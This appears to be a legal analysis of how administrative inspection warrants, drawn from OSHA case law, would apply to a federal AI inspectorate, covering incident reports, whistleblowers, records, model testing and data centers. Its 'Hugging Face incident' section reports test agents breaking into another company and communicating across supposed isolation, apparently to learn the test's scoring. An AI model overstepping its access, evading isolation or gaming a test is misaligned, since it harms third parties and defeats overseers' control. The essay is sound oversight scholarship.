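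OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, which has read *Burkart Randall* broadly. An inspectorate would probably have a better chance of getting a wide warrant there than in Ohio or Florida, but a developer could reply that both Ninth Circuit cases were about ventilation.

A narrow warrant can still allow inspectors to pursue other violations. At a Texas steel foundry, a warrant limited OSHA's inspection to silica, copper, toxic chemicals and noise, but also let the inspector pursue other violations that he observed or that employees reported during the visit, according to OSHRC. In another case, OSHA conceded that its inspection of Delo Screw Products had produced no evidence of the solvent vapors in the complaint, and an OSHRC judge followed *Sarasota Concrete* on how far such an inspection could go.

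### Injuries and violations at Mar-Jac

On February 3, 2016, an employee at Mar-Jac's poultry plant in Georgia tried to repair an electrical panel with an uninsulated screwdriver and suffered severe burns. The company reported the accident the next day, as federal rules required. OSHA inspectors arrived on February 8 and asked to inspect the whole plant. Mar-Jac showed them the accident site and the tools, and gave them its injury logs for 2013 to 2015, but refused to let them inspect the rest of the plant.

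OSHA then got a warrant that covered the electrical hazards, six types of violation that it suspected from the logs, and the remaining hazards in its regional program for poultry plants. The magistrate judge who had issued the warrant changed his mind after a hearing. In *Order Approving RR and Granting Motion to Quash* (2016), the district court agreed with him that OSHA could not expand the accident inspection this far. OSHA had enough evidence to inspect electrical hazards, protective equipment, machine guarding and record-keeping, but it had not shown that it used neutral criteria to select the plant for a broader inspection.

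OSHA could have applied for a narrower warrant. Instead it appealed on five types of hazard, arguing that an injury showed there was a hazard and that a hazard made a violation likely. Steele rejected this reasoning. Under OSHA's own regulations, recording an injury does not mean the employer broke a rule, and log entries were often as short as "irritation/left eye/water". The 25 muscle and joint problems OSHA relied on affected different parts of the body and occurred in different departments. The 2015 log listed seven slips, trips and falls among 1,112 employees, or about 0.6 for every 100 workers.

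An injury does not by itself establish a violation, since a worker can slip on a floor that meets every safety standard. To prove a violation of a standard, OSHA must show that the standard applied, that the employer broke it, that the violation exposed a worker to the hazard, and that the employer knowingly disregarded the law's requirements. OSHA can also rely on an employer's "general duty" to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards, but it must then show that the hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm and that the employer could have prevented it. To issue a warrant, a judge needs only a reasonable suspicion of a violation, but evidence of an injury alone is not enough.

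The decision is a fairly weak precedent. The court did not publish it, so later judges in the circuit do not have to follow it, and the standard of review favored the judge who had quashed the warrant. In a concurring opinion, Judge Adalberto Jordan called the case close and thought injury logs became better evidence as a company's injuries rose above the industry average. The Trinity factory would have been a much stronger example than Mar-Jac because its injury rate was more than three times the national average for manufacturing.

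### What an AI incident report would prove

The FRONTIER Act would set a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents than California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and would define some of those incidents more broadly.

| | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
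| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Unauthorized access to or theft of model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Any case |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any case |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

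Most of these incidents are harms or dangers, like the burns at Mar-Jac. If a developer reported that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights, the report would prove that the service got through the developer's defenses, but the developer might still have done everything the law required.

Harm would be weaker evidence of a violation in AI cases than in OSHA cases. The FRONTIER Act's section on reporting contains no general duty to keep models free of recognized hazards. Its main safety duty would require a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework, which must explain how it protects weights and responds to incidents. To get a warrant after the theft, an official would need to find a promise in the framework and some evidence that the developer had broken it. For example, if the framework required two people to approve every transfer, the incident report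 might provide that evidence by showing that the thief used only one stolen password.

Smaller frontier developers would not have to write a framework. If one had its weights stolen, it could comply fully with that section by reporting the theft within 72 hours.

A late report is easier to use as grounds for a warrant. If another company publicly revealed an incident that the responsible developer had not reported in time, the dates would support a suspicion that the developer had broken the reporting rule. That suspicion would justify inspecting the developer's records of what its staff knew and when, but not its server halls.

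The Commerce Department could make incident reports better evidence. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives received would let the department require further information by regulation, so it could make developers report which parts of the framework applied and whether staff had followed them. The yearly audits might be even more useful, because auditors would have to describe material departures from the framework. At Mar-Jac, OSHA had part of a consultant's report criticizing the company's electrical safety program, and electrical hazards were among the few that the district court let OSHA pursue.

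The inspectorate could not safely respond to every incident report with a full inspection. Because the developer files the report itself, Batchelder's worry about employees with grudges mostly doesn't apply. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer that expected a full inspection would have a reason to decide that an event didn't count as one. A better plan might put sites with reported incidents into a group with a higher chance of selection in the next random draw.

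### Whistleblowers

An employee's complaint is more likely than an incident report to connect a danger to a broken rule, because the employee may know what the framework requires and have seen colleagues ignore it. But many warnings from inside AI companies would not support a warrant because they don't describe a violation. For example, a researcher might write, perhaps correctly, that her employer is moving too fast and that its next model could kill people, without identifying a rule the company broke.

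An employee could help the inspectorate much more by writing that a named team moved the weights on October 3 without the second approval the framework required, and that she saw the transfer in the access log. An official could then swear to the date, the rule and the source of her knowledge. After *Horn Seed*, the official should also explain how the agency received the complaint and what job she held. If she had since left the company, *Sarasota Concrete* suggests that a judge could still rely on her complaint.

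A careful affidavit could easily expose the worker who complained. Perhaps only six people can see that log, and the company would know who they were. OSHA faces a milder version of this problem. Its statute requires a signed complaint that gives the grounds with reasonable particularity, but lets the worker keep her name out of the copy the employer receives. In the Seventh Circuit, a sworn summary could leave out the complainant's name and perhaps her exact role. The official could also look for a second source, such as an auditor's report, so the application did not depend on her alone.

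SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report violations of the law or serious catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but a report of danger can be legally protected without justifying a warrant. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, including a competitor or someone who had never been inside the company. The Commerce Department would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. OSHA, by contrast, must inspect when a worker's complaint gives reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation that threatens physical harm.

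### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

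METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

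If the FRONTIER Act had already been in force and Congress had added a power of entry, the information an official could have given a judge would have changed over the following weeks.

| Date of application | Evidence | Possible violation by OpenAI | What a warrant might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | None without a link to OpenAI | Nothing at OpenAI |
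| July 21 | OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents | None from the attack alone | Probably nothing yet |
| July 24, if OpenAI had filed no report | The 72-hour deadline had probably passed | Late reporting | Records of what staff knew and when |
| August 27 | Agents meant to be isolated had communicated | Breach of the framework, if it promised isolation | The test systems, their logs and monitoring records |

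The July 21 application would have had the same weakness as OSHA's at Mar-Jac. The official could have shown serious harm and named the company responsible for the agents, but could not have identified a rule the company had broken. Unauthorized access to another company's computers can be a crime, but an inspectorate that relied on the hacking laws would risk turning its inspection into a criminal search, which requires ordinary probable cause.

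By late August, the official could have written a much stronger affidavit by quoting any part of OpenAI's framework that dealt with isolating or monitoring agents and citing METR's findings alongside it. Messages between 1,200 supposedly isolated agents would support a reasonable suspicion that the isolation had failed. Such a failure would violate a promise to keep test agents separated, but it might not violate a promise to study the risks of agents working together.

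OpenAI could have replied that it had contained the agents in July, so there was no existing violation to inspect. Under the standard in *Mar-Jac*, evidence of a past violation can be enough to justify a warrant. But the older the failure, the stronger the case for asking only for records.

SB 53 was in force at the time, but it would have helped less. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But it requires them to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, and a break-in at a software company may injure nobody. An official might have argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI by communicating through a channel it had not approved. OpenAI could have answered that using such a channel is not necessarily deceptive, and that the official would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

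Under *Sarasota Concrete*, a warrant in August should have covered the systems that ran the test, wherever they were, and the records of the staff who designed and monitored it. The affidavit would have had to identify each building, possibly including a data center that OpenAI did not own. The warrant would not have covered Hugging Face's computers, although Hugging Face could have consented to an inspection of them. It also would not have covered OpenAI's training clusters or stored weights unless the official could connect them to the failure.

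That connection would probably have depended on software. If OpenAI used the same system to isolate its test agents and to protect its model weights, an official could compare it to a shared ventilation system and argue that a defect found in the test was likely to affect the protection of the weights too. If the test ran on separate networks with separate controls, OpenAI could compare that separation to the concrete walls at Fall River. The official might not know which was true until the test systems had been inspected. In that case, he should follow *Trinity* and ask for the narrow warrant first, then return to the judge if inspectors found that the systems were connected.

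## What inspectors may examine, copy and test

A judge who approves an inspection of a developer's test systems, or of the data center at Mill Road, must also decide what the inspectors may do inside. An administrative inspection warrant describes the place and the things officials may seize, and it usually limits how inspectors may work, who may take part and how long they may stay.

OSHA's rules already covered much of this at the time of *Barlow's*. Inspectors could come during working hours or at other reasonable times, take photographs and samples, and question workers in private, but they could not disrupt the business unreasonably. The order against Barlow, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed in full, repeated much of this language. It also let him send employees along with the inspectors. It set no deadline and required only that the inspectors finish with "reasonable promptness".

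### Records

White thought the limits on a search were particularly important when inspectors wanted documents. OSHA's regulation let them review the records employers had to keep and any others "directly related to the purpose of the inspection". Inspectors had to say at the start which records they wanted, but they could ask for more later. The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's claim that inspectors could do this without a warrant, but it did not say how precisely a warrant must name the records.

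A more detailed ruling came from a dispute at Kings Island, a theme park near Cincinnati. An OSHA inspector visited in September 1982 after an employee complained that fog from a show irritated workers' eyes and airways. The inspector also asked for three years of injury logs to look for health problems in general. The park offered to let him investigate the fog but would not hand over the logs without a warrant, and OSHA cited it for refusing.

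In *McLaughlin v. Kings Island* (1988), the Sixth Circuit held that OSHA needed a warrant or subpoena naming the documents it wanted before it could demand a company's injury records, and that the company had to have a chance to object before facing a citation. OSHA had argued that a company can expect little privacy in records that the law makes it keep. The court disagreed because many employers had kept injury records for their own purposes before the law required it, and the logs could reveal how a business operated. The Eleventh Circuit had ruled the same way in *Brock v. Emerson Electric Company* (1987), where a manager had let inspectors tour the workplace but refused to show them the logs.

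A legal duty to keep a record may still weaken the company's claim. In the theme park's case, OSHRC cited a First Circuit remark that an employer has less of a privacy interest in documents it must maintain. The Sixth Circuit also distinguished laws that require companies to send information to the government. Congress could therefore make developers file some of their training records instead of having inspectors collect them.

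Six years after Kings Island, the same court let OSHA read all the injury records at Trinity's tank factory, because this time OSHA had a warrant that covered them.

### Photographs, interviews and outside experts

OSHA's rules let inspectors photograph anything related to the inspection, as long as they follow the site's own safety rules. At an AI facility, the greater danger is that a photograph could accidentally show confidential information, such as unpublished results on a screen near a server room door. A warrant could require inspectors to check each picture with the company before they leave.

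Interviews have caused less trouble in court. The Eighth Circuit held in 1981 that a warrant for a steel foundry was not too broad just because it let inspectors talk to employees. But such a warrant does not oblige employees to answer, and an agency that needs to compel testimony would normally use a subpoena. An engineer at an AI developer might worry that answering would break a confidentiality agreement. Congress could help by stating that such agreements do not apply to inspectors' questions.

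An AI inspectorate would probably need outside experts, because few government inspectors could interpret a safety test on a new model. It would first have to check that its statute allowed them to join inspections. Around 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency sent private contractors to inspect chemical plants alongside its own staff. The Sixth and Tenth Circuits held that the Clean Air Act did not allow this, the Ninth Circuit held that it did, and the Supreme Court left the question open in *United States v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1984). An AI law should therefore say that contractors may enter, and the warrant should name them or their employer so that the developer can check whether any of them works for a competitor.

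### Air pumps and noise meters

The closest workplace parallel to testing an AI model is probably a dispute about small devices that workers wear on their clothes. Some measure noise, and others pump air through a filter to detect dust or fumes. OSHA preferred them to fixed equipment because exposure depends on where the worker stands.

In January 1978, OSHA inspectors wanted workers at a lumber company's Montana mills to wear sampling devices. The company banned the devices, arguing that they could distract workers or get caught in machinery. OSHA got a warrant that authorized air and noise sampling, but the company posted a notice that wearing the devices was against its policy. The inspectors asked 22 employees to wear them anyway. Sixteen refused, three others changed shifts, and the results from the remaining three were inconclusive. OSHA then asked a judge to stop the company from enforcing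 its ban.

In *Plum Creek Lumber Company v. Hutton* (1979), the Ninth Circuit accepted that OSHA's warrant was valid and that having workers wear measuring devices was a reasonable way to inspect. But it found no law that required the company to let its workers wear them. OSHA had relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction. The Supreme Court had used the act in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. That company regularly used the necessary equipment itself, and the FBI paid for its help. Plum Creek did not use the devices and would have had to pay for any accident. OSHA could also have placed meters near the machines or had its own staff wear the devices and follow workers around, although it said this would take five times as long.

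In *Service Foundry Co., Inc. v. Donovan* (1983), the Fifth Circuit upheld a warrant that let OSHA inspectors attach air-sampling devices to any worker who agreed. The Louisiana foundry had refused the devices in 1982. It had just tested its own air with similar equipment and thought OSHA should use those results. The court held that OSHA could check the company's data without first finding an error in it, and did not have to prove that less intrusive methods would fail. The foundry had to show that the test was unreasonable, for example because OSHA was harassing it.

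The Ninth and Fifth Circuit rulings conflict less than they seem to. Both courts thought the devices were reasonable. The Ninth Circuit held only that a judge could not make a company drop its ban on them when no law required it to, while the Fifth Circuit decided whether OSHA had the power to use them at all. In the meantime, OSHA had also changed its regulation to expressly list the devices as an inspection method. It did so in December 1982 because the Seventh Circuit had complained in 1981 that the old version did not give employers fair warning.

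Other judges have removed this method from a warrant and kept the rest. In *Donovan v. Wollaston Alloys, Inc.* (1982), a district judge ordered a company to comply with a warrant except for the worn devices, but the company still refused to let the inspector in. In *Donovan v. Enterprise Foundry, Inc.* (1984), the First Circuit reversed a judge who had thrown out a whole warrant partly because he saw no valid basis for the devices.

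An AI inspectorate should therefore publish its test methods in a regulation before it asks a judge to approve them, and list each method separately in the warrant. If a judge rejects one, the inspectors can still use the others.

### Five things an AI inspector might do

The table lists five inspection acts, from least to most intrusive. No court has ruled on a warrant for any of them at an AI company, so the last column is based on the workplace cases.

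| Inspection act | What the warrant should specify | Position under the workplace cases |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing security controls | Rooms, doors, cages and terminals; whether photographs are allowed | Supported, with a warrant |
| Reading training and safety-test logs | Model, type of log and dates; whether inspectors may copy | Supported if the warrant names the records (Sixth Circuit) |
| Querying a model on the company's machines | Model version, machine, number and subjects of queries, state of the safeguards, handling of answers | Some support by analogy (Fifth Circuit) |
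| Requiring staff to run a new test | Procedure, staff hours, computing time, conditions for stopping | Opposed unless a law requires it (Ninth Circuit) |
| Copying weights | Exact file, encryption, storage, people with access, deletion date | Not settled by any of these decisions |

**Viewing security controls.** Checking whether a server room door locks is much like checking the guard on a saw. But many of a developer's most important controls exist only in software. To find out which accounts can read the model weights, an inspector has to ask an administrator to open a list on a screen. Treating that list as a record and naming it in the warrant would be safer.

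**Reading training and safety-test logs.** A warrant for "all records bearing on safety" would repeat the worst feature of the order against Barlow. A better warrant would cover the log of every account that read the weights of a named model between October 1 and December 31, 2028. Training logs need particular care because they can show which data a developer used and in what proportions, which competitors would want to know. An inspector checking only whether a model crossed the 10^26 threshold needs just the figures for computing power.

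**Querying a model.** The inspectorate could compare its questions to OSHA's air samples. A developer might object that it has already run the same safety tests, but the foundry's similar argument failed. The comparison is weaker, though, because an air sample measures dust already there, while a query makes the model produce something new, possibly instructions for a weapon. The warrant should therefore specify whether the model's safeguards will be on, whether the machine will have internet access, and who will keep the answers.

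The number of queries an inspector may run also affects what the inspection can find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. An inspector limited to 200 queries would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.999^200). With 3,000 queries, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. A judge who lowered the limit to reduce the burden on the company could therefore leave the inspector unlikely to detect the problem.

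*Plum Creek* would hinder an inspectorate most when it wanted a developer's staff to run a new test, especially in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit decisions bind the federal trial courts. The developer could argue that it would have to bear the risks of a test it had not chosen, and could cite the Hugging Face attack, which began during a cybersecurity test. Its argument would be weaker if the inspectors only wanted it to repeat a test it ran regularly, because the Ninth Circuit noted in the telephone company's case that the company regularly used its equipment for its own purposes. Congress could also require developers to run tests described in the inspectorate's regulations, which would supply the law that was missing in the Montana case.

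A developer might still object under the First Amendment to writing code for a test. In *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal note on government oversight of cloud computing, Lu (2025) argues that forcing providers to write decryption tools would probably compel speech, because the code would contradict their public promises about privacy. A script that feeds questions to a model expresses much less. Many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely performs a function, so the objection would probably fail for most tests.

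**Copying weights.** Copying a model's weights would be physically easy, since a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on one portable drive. It would be much harder to justify legally, because the copy would contain much of the value of the developer's work, unlike the dust samples OSHA takes, which nobody else wants.

The government might argue that copying a model's weights takes nothing from the developer. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who wrote down the serial numbers of stereo equipment had not seized anything, because the owner still had full use of it. But anyone who stole the government's copy of the weights could run the model, while a stolen list of serial numbers would be of little use. The inspectorate would also have to explain why it could not run its tests at the company. The Fifth Circuit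 did not require OSHA to rule out less intrusive methods, but it did let a company argue that a particular search was unreasonable, and a developer would have a very strong argument against the copying of its weights. If Congress wants the government to hold frontier models, it should require delivery by statute, as the Secure AI Act would, rather than leave the decision to a judge reviewing an inspection plan.

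### Several companies in one data center

An inspection of a developer's office mostly affects the developer. At a data center, the operator has a protected interest in its building and business records, the developer has one in its rented hall and data, and other customers have interests of their own. A warrant that names only the street address could cover all of these parties, although the inspectorate may have a reason to inspect only one of them.

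If the developer rents a locked hall, the warrant can name that hall. It should separately cover any of the operator's areas and records that inspectors need, such as the security desk, the power room and the visitor log. It should limit camera footage to the doors of the developer's hall, because other footage would show when rival companies' staff came and went.

In a cloud data center, a warrant may have no fixed hall to name, because the provider's software assigns work to whichever machines are free. A server that trained the developer's model on Monday may hold a hospital's records on Tuesday, so a warrant for "rack 14" could send inspectors to the wrong customer's data. The warrant could instead identify the developer's account and require the operator to look up the machines in use when inspectors arrive. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court did not change the particularity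 rule for digital searches. It left particularity to the court of appeals, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

An inspectorate might try to avoid the developer's objections by asking the operator for information. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Lu expects courts to apply this to the amount of computing power a customer buys and uses, but not to the encrypted data it processes. A customer that encrypts its data is deliberately keeping the operator out.

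*Chatrie*, decided after Lu's article, makes even the first half of that prediction less certain. The police had used a warrant to get about two hours of a suspect's phone location data from Google. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the suspect had agreed to share his location with Google. According to NC Criminal Law, the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. A company's monthly use of processors reveals far less than a person's movements, so Lu may still be right. But the operator can also object to a search of its own business records, so the inspectorate should still name the usage records in a warrant or subpoena.

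The operator may be unable to provide anything more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside an isolated part of the hardware that the provider cannot read. Inspectors who took a storage drive from such a system could not read the data on it, which might include other customers' files. They would need the developer to unlock its own data. Lu doubts that Congress could solve this by ordering providers to build a way in for the government, because that would expose every customer in order to find a few dangerous models.

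Congress also could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by making operators do the search. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies act as private parties when they choose to scan for images of child sexual abuse, even though federal law requires them to report what they find. Lu thinks the result could be different if a law forced cloud providers to examine customers' training data, which they do not seem to do now. A court might then treat the providers as government agents and their examination as a government search.

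### Ways to see less

An inspectorate can reduce many of these problems by collecting less. The Fifth Circuit's decision suggests that inspectors do not have to use the least intrusive method, but doing so would help them argue that their inspections invade privacy only to a limited degree, as *Camara* assumed. However, each available way of collecting less makes some kinds of cheating easier.

The simplest method is to read records on the company's premises without copying them. The inspector sits at a company computer, checks the named logs and writes down only whether they meet the rule. This keeps trade secrets out of government files, but the company controls what appears on the screen. If a dispute arises later, the inspector has no copy to show whether the log has changed.

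To help guard against changes between visits, inspectors could put numbered, tamper-evident seals on a server cabinet, photograph them, and check at the next visit that they were intact. The seals would show whether someone had opened the cabinet, but not what the machines inside had been computing. Repairs would also make the seals harder to maintain. If 5 percent of the chips in a 25,000-chip cluster needed work each year, technicians would open more than three cabinets a day on average, and someone would have to witness or record each repair.

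Inspectors could also bring a sealed computer to test a model. The developer would load the model's weights, the inspectorate would load secret questions, and the computer would output only a score and then erase both. Neither side would learn the other's secrets if the computer worked as promised, but each would have to trust hardware and software that the other might have altered. For a two-terabyte model, the computer would also be large and expensive, because it would need at least 11 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

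Inspectors could confirm which model they were testing, without copying it, by checking its digital fingerprint, called a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the weights changes the string, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. If the inspectorate records a model's hash in January and the company's file produces the same hash in June, the file is the same. A matching hash would not show that the company was using that file to serve its researchers, or that it had no other model on another server.

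Lu also describes chips that could measure how much computing a customer had done, and where, and report only those figures, so the operator would not have to look at the data. But the figures would not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and the inspectorate would need a way to detect modified chips. Older machines without these features would need another kind of check.

To check a training record more thoroughly, inspectors could pick a short stretch of the run at random, have the company repeat it from a saved copy of the model, and compare the results. If the company had falsified 2 percent of the run, repeating 50 randomly chosen stretches would give inspectors about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch. Small rounding differences between machines could make honest results disagree slightly, so the rules would need to allow a tolerance, and a careful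 company might keep its falsifications within it. Legally, the repeat would also count as a test performed by the company's staff, so *Plum Creek* could prevent inspectors from requiring it unless Congress had done so.

### Inspectors who stay

Some recent proposals would put examiners inside AI companies permanently, and an inspectorate might want meters that send it readings every hour. A warrant for a single visit probably could not authorize either. The warrant for the Louisiana foundry, for example, required inspectors to begin within ten days and finish within a reasonable time. If inspectors could stay as long as they liked, they would decide for themselves when to search, which is the discretion that worried White in *Barlow's*.

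A warrant can authorize surveillance for a fixed period. In criminal cases, federal law allows wiretaps for up to 30 days and tracking devices for up to 45, and judges can extend both. But those orders require ordinary probable cause, and it is uncertain whether a neutral plan could justify similar surveillance. An inspectorate would have the best chance if its plan put inspectors at every site training a covered model, but only while training lasted. The 116-day run described earlier would need four consecutive 30-day warrants. At each renewal, the judge could ask what the inspectors had examined and whether they still needed to be there.

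Resident inspectors would also need a narrower list of permitted tasks than visiting inspectors. A warrant could let them watch access to one server hall and review the previous day's log of model weight transfers. If it also let them sit in on research meetings, they would soon learn more about the company than any housing or factory inspector could, and a court would have good reason to say that *Camara* did not cover their inspections.

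Cases about tracking devices suggest that meters would raise similar difficulties. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and tracked the car for four weeks. The Supreme Court held that attaching the device to gather information was a search. Five justices, in separate opinions that Lu discusses, were also concerned about how much long-term tracking reveals. A meter that officials bolted to a developer's server rack would also be a physical intrusion, even if it recorded only electricity use.

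Courts have disagreed about rules that require whole industries to use monitoring devices. In 2016, the Seventh Circuit upheld a rule requiring trucks to have electronic devices that record drivers' hours, because trucking was closely regulated. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit struck down a requirement for GPS trackers on charter fishing boats. The court relied on administrative law but said the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment as well. An AI developer would compare itself to the boat owners, because AI development has no long history of federal inspection.

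The inspectorate could get much of the same information with less legal risk by making companies report it. Lu thinks a duty to disclose routine figures such as computing time would probably survive a constitutional challenge, while a duty to disclose the content of customers' work might not. A data center operator could send daily totals from its own meters, so no official would need to install anything or remain in the building. The inspectorate would still have to check that the meters were accurate. Under the Fifth Circuit's decision in the foundry case, it could seek a warrant for an ordinary visit to test them without evidence that the readings were wrong.

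## Applying for a warrant, carrying it out and contesting it

If the Ohio metal-stamping plant, which OSHA selected for its injury rate, turns an inspector away on a Monday, OSHA might get inside by Friday, or the two sides might spend months in court. The timing depends mostly on how hard the plant contests the inspection.

### From the refusal to the judge

After a refusal, the inspector asks for the reason, leaves and tells the area director. If the director decides to seek a warrant through the agency's lawyers, OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* requires the director to send them a written account within 48 hours. The director has to name the person who refused, state whether the refusal came at the door, at the opening meeting or partway through the tour, and list the methods the inspectors may need, such as interviews, photographs and air sampling.

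The lawyers add the affidavit on how OSHA selected the plant and take the application to a federal magistrate judge, whom the district judges appoint to a renewable eight-year term. The Occupational Safety and Health Act does not say who may issue warrants, but federal law lets district courts give magistrate judges additional duties, and courts have generally accepted inspection warrants as one of these. An area director can apply without a lawyer present if his regional superiors approve. Businesses objected that someone without legal training might mislead the judge. In *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980), OSHA replied that police officers routinely apply for warrants without a lawyer.

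Magistrate judges normally act only within their own district. An AI inspectorate that wanted to visit a developer's office in San Francisco and its data center in Texas on the same morning would need two warrants from two judges, who might disagree about the same inspection plan. Congress could avoid this by letting one court issue warrants for every site in an inspection.

### Warrants without notice

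In *Barlow's*, White suggested ex parte warrants as a way to keep inspections a surprise, but OSHA's own regulation did not clearly allow them. After a refusal, 29 CFR 1903.4 called for "appropriate action, including compulsory process, if necessary", without specifying whether "compulsory process" included ex parte warrants.

Cerro Metal Products argued that OSHA's regulation did not let the agency seek ex parte warrants. In late 1978 a federal judge in Pennsylvania agreed and barred OSHA from seeking them. A month later OSHA amended the regulation to allow them, without first asking for public comment. In *Cerro Metal Products v. Marshall* (E.D. Pa. 1979), the judge held the amendment invalid for that reason, although he accepted that the Constitution allows ex parte warrants. A divided panel of the Third Circuit affirmed in April 1980. The Tenth Circuit had reached the opposite result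 in *Marshall v. W and W Steel Co.* (1979), as had most district courts that considered the question. In 1981 Garza and Rubin, two Fifth Circuit judges who wrote separately in *Donovan v. Huffines Steel Co.*, sided with Cerro.

By then OSHA had fixed the problem by adopting the change again in October 1980, this time after public comment. The January 2025 version of the regulation on FindLaw still calls ex parte warrants "the preferred form of compulsory process". Congress could spare an AI inspectorate the same litigation by putting "ex parte" in the statute.

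The comments on the 1980 rule also show how long contested hearings can take. OSHA inspected Cerro 42 days after applying for a warrant. OSHA's New York lawyers had handled 15 contested warrant proceedings since *Barlow's*. Three had taken three months each, and another had gone eight months without a decision. Employers argued that a hearing would at least settle the warrant's validity at the start. OSHA replied that some companies, including Cerro, had kept contesting the warrant after losing at the hearing.

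Somebody also sent OSHA a company memo warning staff that inspectors would arrive the following week. It added: "You have the advantage of time."

Several employers pointed out that OSHA itself gives up the element of surprise by asking for consent first, since a company that refuses knows that inspectors will probably return. The regulation addresses this by requiring officials to get a warrant before the first visit when they judge it necessary or desirable, such as when the employer has refused before, the site is far from the office, or the inspection needs special equipment or experts. AI inspections would often meet the last condition. OSHA said that inspectors who already had a warrant would still ask for consent before showing it.

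### How often employers refuse

In 1980, between 2 and 3 percent of employers refused entry, or almost 1,400 refusals a year. Just under 5 percent had demanded a warrant in the first months after *Barlow's*.

Between October 1978 and April 1980, magistrates granted OSHA 918 warrants. In another 305 cases, either OSHA's lawyers declined to pursue the request or a magistrate denied it. In 456 more, OSHA or its lawyers withdrew the request, as they might if an employer changed its mind. One critic concluded that about a quarter of completed proceedings had ended in a denial, apparently by dividing 305 by the sum of 918 and 305. OSHA correctly answered that the 305 included cases its own lawyers had dropped. But without a separate count of denials, the figures are weak evidence for OSHA's claim that magistrates do not rubber-stamp applications.

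No recent national refusal rate seems to be available. OSHA's *2024 enforcement summary* reports 34,625 inspections in fiscal year 2024. At the 1980 rate, employers would have refused roughly 700 to 1,000 of them, but the rate may have changed greatly since then.

These figures are a poor guide to AI companies. For a small firm, hiring a lawyer to fight an inspection may cost more than the inspection. A frontier developer already has lawyers and has much more to hide from competitors. It might demand a warrant every time, if only to get the limits of the search in writing.

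### Service, contempt and motions to quash

OSHA normally starts the inspection within 24 hours of receiving the warrant. If the Ohio plant's manager still refuses, the inspector must ask directly whether the company is refusing to comply with the warrant, and then leave. The Fifth Circuit has suggested that officials could use force, but in 1980 OSHA said its general policy was to start contempt proceedings instead. Under the current manual, a U.S. marshal can accompany the inspector in unusual cases, such as when there is a risk of violence.

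Contempt means disobeying a court's order. A magistrate judge usually cannot punish this kind of refusal herself, so she certifies the facts to a district judge, who holds a hearing. In civil contempt, the judge can set a daily fine that stops when the company lets the inspectors in.

Maczynski lists four ways for a company to challenge a warrant. It can ask a court to block the warrant before it is issued, but only if it knows about the application. It can refuse entry and ask the court to quash the warrant. It can let the inspectors in and then sue to stop further enforcement, or it can contest the inspection before OSHRC.

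Of these ways to contest an ex parte warrant, only refusing entry and moving to quash might keep the inspectors out while a judge decides, but the company risks contempt. The Third Circuit has said that a company that does this should file its motion quickly and, if it loses, appeal quickly. It worked for Mar-Jac. According to Counsel Stack's *Memorandum Order*, another court quashed a warrant in *Amoco Oil v. Marshall*, where the company had objected to a striking employee joining the inspection. A New Jersey employer that turned OSHA away was less successful. Lion Technology's *Can an Employer Refuse an OSHA Inspection?* (2025) reports that a federal court confirmed OSHA's power to select workplaces at random or by using some kinds of statistics.

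If the Ohio plant lets the inspectors in, it can still challenge the warrant before OSHRC when it contests a citation, and then in a court of appeals, but by then OSHA will already have inspected the plant. This may not matter much to a metal-stamping plant with ordinary machinery, but an AI developer that won its appeal two years later could not make its research secret again.

### Keeping the evidence out

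A company that challenges a completed inspection usually wants the court or agency to apply the exclusionary rule, which bars the government from using evidence from an illegal search. In OSHRC's *Smith Steel Casting Company*, OSHA had cited the company over respirators and hearing protection. Administrative law judge Edwin Salyers declared the warrant invalid because OSHA had obtained it ex parte under the 1978 version of its regulation, which the Fifth Circuit had rejected in *Huffines*. In OSHRC's *Davis Metal Stamping, Inc.*, a Dallas company also argued that OSHA had no authority to obtain its warrant ex parte.

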